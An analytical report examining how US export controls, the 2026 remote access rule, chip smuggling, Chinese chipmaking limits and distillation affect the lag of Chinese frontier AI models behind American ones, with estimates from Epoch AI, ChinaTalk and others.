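# Political and economic factors that could slow AI development in China relative to the United States

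## How far behind China is, and what would count as evidence of a cause

Most companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the best performance available at a given time, are in the United States or China, and the American companies lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model to top its capabilities index between 2023 and the start of 2026 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

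Observers offer many reasons for the lag. US law restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Chinese AI companies raise far less private money than American ones, and some of the country's best researchers work abroad. Beijing also has rules on what chatbots may say, which chips companies should buy and who may leave the country. A change of policy could end some of these conditions, but others could last for decades. It is hard to show that any one of them has slowed Chinese AI.

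### The companies and the state

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are young companies whose main product is AI models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, and faculty and graduates of Tsinghua University founded the other three. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and competed with o1, then the best reasoning model from the American company OpenAI. The chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value the following week, according to *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a study by the security company Recorded Future. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned (Shen 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October. Z.ai, also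 known as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are much larger. They make the Qwen, Doubao and Hunyuan models respectively, and they can pay for them with income from their shopping, video and games businesses.

The state builds few frontier models itself, but it shapes the conditions these companies work under. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The National Natural Science Foundation and the Chinese Academy of Sciences pay for much of the basic research. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, invests in chip companies and held minority stakes in at least 74 of them in early 2023, according to Recorded Future. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and registers public generative AI services, and it had approved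 302 of these services by January 2025. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, and the Ministry of Commerce influence whether companies can buy foreign chips or sell themselves to foreign owners.

### Compute, open weights and distillation

Training a model means adjusting its parameters until it performs well, usually over weeks and on thousands of chips. This takes computing power, or compute. Companies also need compute to run the finished model, which means using it to answer requests, and to do experiments before committing to a large training run. A company short of compute therefore tries fewer ideas, trains smaller models and serves fewer users.

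One way to compare models is by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Epoch AI estimates about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, and about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. That is roughly eleven times as many for GPT-5, though Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Stocks of chips are usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), after Nvidia's H100 chip. Each chip counts in proportion to its rated processing power, so a thousand chips with half the rating of an H100 make 500 H100e. The unit doesn't account for memory or the connections between chips, so two stocks with the same H100e total can perform quite differently in use.

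An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from open source, which also requires the training data and code. China's best-known models are mostly open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so most studies of the "open–closed gap" also serve as studies of the gap between China and the United States. They are an imperfect substitute because some strong Chinese models are closed, and American companies also publish open-weight models, which trail the best Chinese ones.

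Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, takes little data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a case where about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and adds that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Its rough guess is that distillation lets a company come close to the frontier with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

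### Measures of the gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. It measures a model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on the Progress Index, a combined measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points by 3 December.

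Other groups look back in the same way with different models and tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index and keeps another for cybersecurity, with results in its *Open-weight models*. Two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. AISI's results appear in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separates benchmarks with public questions from those with secret ones.

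| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
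| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, suite of benchmarks | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, 9 public benchmarks | Undated | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, 8 private benchmarks | Undated | 8 to 10 months |

Much of the spread in estimates of China's lag comes from differences in what the tests measure. Chinese models do worse on long tasks in which an early mistake spoils everything after it. In AISI's study, GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older on short security problems. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the security skills or the ability to sustain a long plan. The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking even within one field. Z.ai's GLM-5.3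 beat the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI at finding known software flaws but lost to both at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A second reason is that some benchmarks publish their questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the questions can leak into training data unintentionally. That would explain why Chinese models lag much further behind on private benchmarks, and it suggests that the shortest estimates somewhat understate the lag.

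The measured lag also depends on the dates used, because between releases it grows by one day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind when Raschka took his reading 29 days later. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that users could already reach the model through Moonshot's own service from 23 October. Counted from that day, the lag was about 52 days. Estimates for this one model can therefore range from under two months to over three, even when everyone agrees on how good it is.

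Gaps measured in points vary even more. She Zongming's column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) cited a calculation by Artificial Analysis that Kimi K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between open and closed models on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. Six weeks later, after American companies had released new models, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Trend lines drawn through such figures deserve little trust. The title of Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* comes from a trend line that projected parity on that date, but Raschka measured a 93-day gap that day.

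The difference in ability that a month of lag represents depends on how fast models are improving. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the lagging models can. If progress sped up, the same lag would mean a larger difference.

All these estimates leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the scores earlier in private. This omission probably makes the American lead look smaller than it is, because companies can use stronger internal models to speed up their own research, and those with the most compute can run the most copies. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, but nobody has published a comparison. For late 2026, a reasonable estimate of China's lag is three months for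 general work on familiar kinds of tests, and six months or more for security work and problems that developers have not seen.

### Following and leading

China could be only slightly behind and still have a large handicap, because following costs less than leading. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with so little compute can compensate in three ways: inventing better methods faster than their rivals, copying methods their rivals have already proved, or distilling their rivals' models. Only the first could take them past the frontier, and Epoch AI expects richer companies to do better at it because testing new ideas takes compute. Google and OpenAI produced the modern language model, the laws that relate performance to scale, and the reasoning model.

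Developers can copy AI systems quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. But copying still involves a minimum lag. A company that learned every detail of a rival's model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the rival would continue its own development during that time.

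This makes it harder to infer a cause from the size of the gap. If American companies keep showing what is possible, China might have a severe shortage of chips or money and still stay about four months behind. The harm would show in how rarely Chinese companies make an advance first. The essay *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* relays a similar account from people its author spoke to, in which DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and other Chinese companies close the remaining distance through further training. If that account is right, China's chances of a real breakthrough depend on very few teams.

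### Where a delay can come from

US policy, Chinese policy and ordinary economic conditions in China can each hold Chinese developers back. The US government restricts the supply of chips, chipmaking tools and, since November 2026, large amounts of computing power from overseas data centres. The Chinese government censors models, steers companies towards Chinese chips and controls who and what may leave the country. The economic conditions include how much investors will risk on a company without profits and how much customers will pay for software.

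Foreign and domestic causes overlap. US export controls hurt Chinese AI developers only because Chinese factories cannot make enough good substitutes. Recorded Future reported in May 2025 that Huawei's AI chips had a yield of about 40 percent, meaning that about six in ten were unusable. This weakness mattered little to developers while Chinese companies could buy freely from Nvidia, but the controls made it a bottleneck.

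The delays from each cause therefore can't simply be added up. Suppose Chinese developers lose three months to a shortage of chips. Either lifting the export controls or building a domestic chip industry as good as Taiwan's would recover all three months. Each cause is in that sense responsible for the whole delay, but the total is still three months, not six. The causes also affect one another over time. Recorded Future judges that the controls have pushed Beijing to spend more on its own chip industry, so a measure that slows China in 2026 could leave it less dependent on foreign chips in 2036.

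### How to judge a proposed cause

Factors differ in how long they last. A licensing rule can change in a week, and an election or a summit may be enough to change it. Investment habits, universities' reputations and the skill needed to make advanced chips take years to change. A temporary rule can still have lasting effects if companies or researchers leave because of it and do not return.

A factor can burden Chinese AI developers without slowing frontier research, so a claim that it does slow that research has to explain how it affects model development. Recorded Future, for example, concludes that China's AI regulations probably delay products meant for the public, but it expects little effect on frontier research because a team that does not release its model to the public avoids most of the burden. Anyone who thinks censorship slows frontier research therefore has to identify another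 way it could do so, such as by reducing revenue or taking up researchers' time.

Most arguments are weakest when they try to show that China was delayed compared with what would otherwise have happened. In the autumn of 2026, for example, people drew opposite conclusions about distillation from release dates that support neither. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Chinese companies released no notable flagship model for more than two months, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several. Anthropic had tightened its defences against distillation, and US officials had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* discusses that accusation alongside K3's uneven test results. Many people took the gap in releases as proof that Chinese progress had depended on copying. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, She Zongming took it as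 proof that Chinese progress had not. But two months is an ordinary interval between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also Kimi K3 with further training, the stage at which distilled answers help most, and outsiders do not know what data Moonshot used.

Better evidence comes from comparing companies affected by a new rule with similar ones that are not, or the months before a sudden change with the months after. A company's own statements are useful when it admits to a delay it would rather hide, but less so when they support its request for subsidies or looser rules.

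A problem that affects China and the United States equally cannot explain a gap between them. Recorded Future lists immigration among the American advantages, but warns that cuts to public science funding and visa actions against international students put that advantage at risk.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts differ partly because people disagree about where China stands now. In July 2026 an unnamed Anthropic executive put Claude six to 12 months ahead of its Chinese competitors, while Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought Chinese models might be only two or three months behind. Both estimates come from Bloomberg, as cited in Guancha's *"中国AI只差两三个月"，硅谷坐不住了* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went further, titling a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", as Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces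 AI gap with U.S* notes.

Recorded Future argued in May 2025 that China was unlikely to take a sustained lead over the United States by 2030, though its models might lead at times or in some sectors. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and now leads AI research at Tencent, thinks a Chinese firm could be in front within three to five years. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, expects the outcome to depend more on economics than on ability, because only revenue will pay for the next round of investment. In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI saw little chance of the gap narrowing much over the next two or three years, and quoted Tang Jie of Z.ai, who suspected it was widening. Epoch AI made no firm prediction beyond that period because so much depends on how many chips Chinese companies can buy, rent, smuggle or make.

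## Moonshot, Z.ai and access to foreign computing power

Chinese AI companies can get advanced computing power by buying American chips with the US government's permission, buying smuggled ones, renting chips in overseas data centres or using chips made in China. US export controls have limited legal purchases of American chips since October 2022, and companies turned to smuggled and rented ones. In November 2026 the US government restricted renting too. A week later Reuters reported that Z.ai's next flagship model was late, and that Moonshot expected long delays if it lost its rented chips.

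### Export controls from the A100 to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls. Companies need a licence from BIS to export certain chips. For the most sensitive exports, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally refuses the licence.

The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. It ended sales of Nvidia's A100 to China, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept them outside the rule. In October 2023, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, BIS replaced the connection speed criterion with performance density, a measure of processing power relative to a chip's area. That ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China too.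 Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15 percent of the processing power of the H200 sold elsewhere, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives rough estimates of China's legal purchases of each Nvidia chip.

| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips bought | H100e |
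|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Including a small number of chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, the total is about 460,000 H100e. More than 80 percent of that arrived after the controls began, in chips that American companies had designed to comply with them. Chinese companies therefore had American chips when they were developing their 2023 and 2024 models.

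The controls then tightened and loosened within a year. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the much more powerful H200 to China, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

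The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on 15 January 2026 and introduced case-by-case review for the H200 and for chips of similar or lower performance. An exporter has to show that its sales to China will not delay American orders. Its shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory also has to test samples of the chips before they leave the country. Bringing them into the United States for these tests would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff.

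BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted to install chips abroad, so a Chinese company was more likely to get permission to put an H200 in Shanghai than in Singapore.

### The remote access rule

Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have needed a licence to buy advanced chips for their overseas sites since November 2023, and that BIS restated the requirement in May 2026. They could still rent the same chips from a foreign owner. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network did not fall under the export rules. Chinese companies made heavy use of such rentals. The projects ChinaTalk counted include a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that links ByteDance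 with the American company Oracle, and others for Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule covers computing power provided to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also applies when a data centre that already has the chips starts to serve these companies.

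The threshold for a "large amount" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the trillions of operations it can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100e. Data centres that share resources over a network count as one, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm Morrison Foerster.

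That is very little for a frontier developer. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 760 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed would need about seven months to do the computation used to train Kimi K2.5, and about seven years for GPT-5. A company might rent smaller amounts of computing power at several unconnected sites. This would help it serve customers and run small experiments, but would be much less useful for a large training run, in which thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly.

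Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS also now requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from the shipment requirement if they meet reporting conditions.

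How much computing power Chinese companies will lose depends mostly on how BIS handles licence applications. It has promised to review them case by case, without a presumption of denial, so it could approve many or almost none. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that users see. ByteDance and Alibaba run huge systems of this kind, and data centre operators may find it hard to tell whether a customer is using their chips for recommendations or to train a language model. Morrison Foerster adds that it is unclear how this exemption fits with the 90-day deadline, and that BIS has made "contestable" assertions about the legality of past rentals. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterwards.

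By late November, some data centre operators in Asia were already approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips had fallen by 7 percent since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. This is consistent with Chinese customers leaving the market, though many other things affect the price.

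### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It had not done so by 26 November, when Reuters published its report. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The person said Z.ai had still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new restrictions on computing power could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

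Moonshot rents most of its training capacity abroad. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it usually leaves six months between major releases, and that it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

GLM-5.5 missed its November date, and the only explanation on record is the safeguards. The remote access rule can hardly have caused the delay, because it had been in force for only a week and existing suppliers still had almost three months to get licences. At both companies, the delays attributed to chips are still forecasts. As of early December 2026, there is therefore somewhat better evidence that American AI companies have slowed Chinese developers by blocking distillation than that the remote access rule has.

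The two restrictions make each other worse. A company that can't train on a stronger model's answers has to produce more of its own training data and find more of its own solutions, and both take compute. If distillation had cut a developer's compute needs to a third, losing both distillation and half its chips would make the same work take six times as long.

A longer interval between releases would also increase Moonshot's average lag. Suppose each major Kimi model arrives two months behind the best American models. If releases are six months apart, the lag grows to eight months just before the next one and averages five. If they are 12 months apart, it grows to 14 months and averages eight. The average lag would therefore rise by about three months, provided that the new models were just as competitive on release. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would offset some of that increase.

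Reuters did not name its sources, and their account of the delay to GLM-5.5 is easier to believe than the reason given for it. Two people said that Z.ai had planned to release the model in November, and it did not appear that month. Only one of them gave a reason, which was an American crackdown. Z.ai gains little from appearing to depend on American models, which makes this explanation more credible, but a crackdown is also a less embarrassing excuse than a failed training run. GLM-5.5 is also about four times as large as the 750-billion-parameter model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November, and ordinary engineering trouble could easily delay a model after such a jump in size.

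Moonshot's usual interval between releases is also easy to check, because Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. Its forecast deserves less trust. The company could use it to seek subsidies or import permits, and American supporters of the controls have no reason to dispute one that makes their policy look effective. The forecast also assumes a complete loss of overseas computing power, but BIS may grant licences and still allows rentals below the threshold. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes similar pressure from chip rules and American AI companies, but journalists at both outlets may have spoken to the same people.

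If Moonshot's next major model arrives on schedule in early 2027, the result will be inconclusive, because the company could have done most of the training before its suppliers' deadline. The model after that, due in the middle of 2027, will be a better test.

### How a shortage slows research

DeepSeek has publicly admitted that it is short of computing power. From 15 November 2026, its chatbot no longer let users continue long conversations that had been inactive for 72 hours, and it read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of long files. Many users complained. DeepSeek told users that the cause was insufficient compute, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026).

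DeepSeek's statement is better evidence than an anonymous forecast because the company made it openly and annoyed its own customers by doing so. The limits began four days before the remote access rule took effect, which suggests that the shortage predates the rule, but they do not show how much of it comes from export controls. Some users told DeepSeek that they would pay for a subscription if it offered one. If DeepSeek charged them, it could afford more chips or would have fewer requests to answer. American AI companies also cap how much their customers can use.

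When DeepSeek gains users, it must either turn some of them away or take chips from its researchers. A company that charges for its models loses revenue it needs for more computing power when it turns users away. At first, export controls affected training more than running finished models. Until April 2025, Chinese companies could buy plenty of H20s, which ChinaTalk considers arguably better than H100s for running models, though they are much worse for training. The restriction on the H20 therefore made it harder to serve users as well.

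Ten thousand H100s, again at 40 percent of their rated speed, could do the computation to train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about 17 days, but a run the size of GPT-5's would occupy them for more than six months. During that time, the developer couldn't use them to serve customers or test ideas. A developer with that many chips would probably choose a smaller run. If it chose the large one and discovered a mistake halfway through, it would lose three months.

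The loss of experiments may matter more in the long run. Many methods that work in small models fail in larger ones, and a team that can run few experiments has to guess more often which methods will still work. But a team with a tenth of the compute can make more than a tenth of the progress, because a sensible team gives up its least promising experiments first. This helps to explain how Chinese companies stay within months of American ones that have far more chips.

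Companies can also get more out of what they already have. Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on an existing model and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Caixin reported that several Chinese developers turned to other products for growth, including application suites, as updates to their models slowed. These products may be good for business, but they do little to close the gap with American models.

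### China's share of the world's computing power

Epoch AI has published two seemingly contradictory estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 is in China and 72 percent is in the United States.

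The lower estimate counts chips by owner, using company accounts, sales data and analysts' estimates, and leaves out smuggled chips. The higher estimate counts chips by location, using customs records, and includes chips made in China. Customs records can pick up some smuggled equipment, because Chinese officials may record the arrival of servers that no other country recorded as exports. The two estimates also cover slightly different periods. Neither counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad toward China's total. If ByteDance rents a chip in Johor from a foreign company, the lower estimate counts it under the foreign owner and the higher one counts it under Malaysia.

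ChinaTalk tried to count everything that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is and whoever owns it.

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
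| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the newsletter's figure for the world's stock, 20 million H100e. A separate estimate in the same newsletter, based on the computing power that Chinese models would need for training and use, is also about 2.8 million.

These figures are roughly consistent with Epoch AI's. If Chinese companies own 5 percent, smuggled chips add about 3 percentage points by Epoch AI's estimate, and rented chips add another 5, bringing the total to 13 percent. A fair estimate is that Chinese companies have openly bought 5 percent and could use about 13 or 14 percent before the remote access rule.

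Rented chips make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total, and many are more advanced than anything China can buy legally or make. A strict licensing policy could therefore hurt more than any earlier control. Moonshot's dependence on overseas training capacity suggests that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk had doubted this because signals take time to travel between China and the data centres. The chips that train a model have to communicate quickly with one another, but the engineers who supervise them can be in another country.

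Even at the highest of these shares, China is far behind the United States. Google alone owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, nearly twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese companies combined. American owners rent much of their capacity to customers around the world, so national totals overstate the capacity available to American AI developers. But Chinese developers also have to share their smaller total with the rest of the country's economy.

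### Smuggled chips

Smuggled computing power is the hardest part of the total to measure. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China illegally through the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median is about a third of the computing power inside China and roughly equal to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips reaching buyers in China. For the first estimate, it added up the chips that US indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for most of them. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China.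 Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI lowered the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light. Its median estimate was about 530,000 H100e.

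Epoch AI based its second estimate on vendors of banned chips in China. Journalists have found dozens of them, some selling a few hundred chips a year and others many thousands. Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of vendors by their probable sales and added an allowance for buyers who avoid the open market, which gave a median of about 700,000. For both estimates, it used a computer to draw random values repeatedly for each unknown quantity, producing a range of possible totals. It then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first because court documents support some of its figures.

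The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI chose this rate partly by looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80 percent possible. Other studies have reached similar totals, but they are not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk built its own estimate on that figure, and Epoch AI adapted part of the same model.

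Trade data provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia.

Smuggled chips are also less useful than the same number of legally bought ones. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia will not service them, and it is unclear how well other engineers can keep a large cluster running. Many buyers order only a few hundred at a time. The supply may have shrunk in 2026, because investigators have broken up several of the largest operations. But if the remote access rule makes renting much harder, the incentive to smuggle will grow again, as it did after the H20 restriction of April 2025.

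### Whether the controls backfire

Critics argue that the controls help China in the end, because a shortage of chips forces its developers to become more efficient and its chipmakers to improve. Even if these effects are real, the controls have backfired only if China ends up in a stronger position than if it had been able to buy American chips freely.

The argument about efficiency draws heavily on DeepSeek's R1, which seemed to have cost far less than its American rivals. Reuters also describes low cost as a key advantage of Chinese companies. But DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s, American chips that it could buy legally until October 2023 and that matched the H100's processing power. DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence of what a skilled team can do with a modest number of good chips, but weak evidence that a lack of good chips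 makes a team better.

Efficiency also has to make up for a very large difference in computing power. If one company has ten times as many chips as another, the one with fewer chips needs methods ten times as efficient to train an equally capable model in the same time, and it has to keep those methods to itself. Chinese companies publish many of their models and techniques, so American developers can use the best ones with more chips. Some of the apparent efficiency also comes from distillation, which depends on someone else having paid to develop the stronger model.

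Chinese companies' behaviour is strong evidence that the chip shortage hurts them. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times their original price. Chinese companies have also gone to great trouble to rent chips overseas, which they would not do if the shortage helped their research.

The argument about Chinese chipmakers is more plausible. Recorded Future thinks the controls have pushed Beijing to spend more on its chip industry, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips account for about half of the computing power inside the country. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the largest source of computing power in China, at least on paper. This happened while official sales of Nvidia's chips had stopped, which is consistent with the controls creating customers for Huawei.

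But a larger share of a small market has not made up for the chips China lost. China's share of the world's computing power fell over the same period, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It is also unclear how much of the growth in Chinese chipmaking would have happened without American pressure. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had allowed them again, which suggests it would have protected its chipmakers to some extent anyway.

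The controls have therefore probably slowed Chinese AI so far, although loopholes, smuggling and renting have reduced the effect. Over ten years or more, they could backfire if customers who would have bought from Nvidia instead fund a Chinese industry that eventually matches it. That looks unlikely before 2030, because Epoch AI forecasts that without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

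## Huawei's chips and the policy of buying Chinese

Chinese developers who cannot buy or rent enough American chips can use Chinese ones, mostly from Huawei. The Shenzhen company, best known for telephone networks and smartphones, sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips, but Epoch AI attributes about 80 percent of China's domestic output of AI computing power to Huawei.

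Huawei's Ascend chips are less powerful than Nvidia's AI chips, and Huawei makes fewer of them. The Chinese government has still discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips, including some that the US government would allow them to buy. This policy adds to the shortage of computing power caused by the limits of China's chip factories.

### Lithography, density and yield

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data quickly. Huawei designs its logic dies but relies on other companies to make most of them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which also manufactures for Nvidia, made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei in violation of US export controls, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. In September 2025,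 they expected this stock to run out within nine months. Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all of them. SMIC instead uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, each of which takes time and can introduce an error. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese companies to produce their own advanced machines until after 2030.

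Older machines also limit how many transistors fit on a die. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million per square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030 as both companies improve.

Huawei could make up for this with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield, or share of dies that work, is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of 12 percent.

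This probably explains why Huawei's flagship chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has about a third less rated processing power than its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. With the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the smaller dies would raise yield from 18 to 35 percent, and the same amount of silicon would provide about 3.3 times as many working dies. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that argues for keeping export controls, McGuire took the drop in processing power as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips in quantity.

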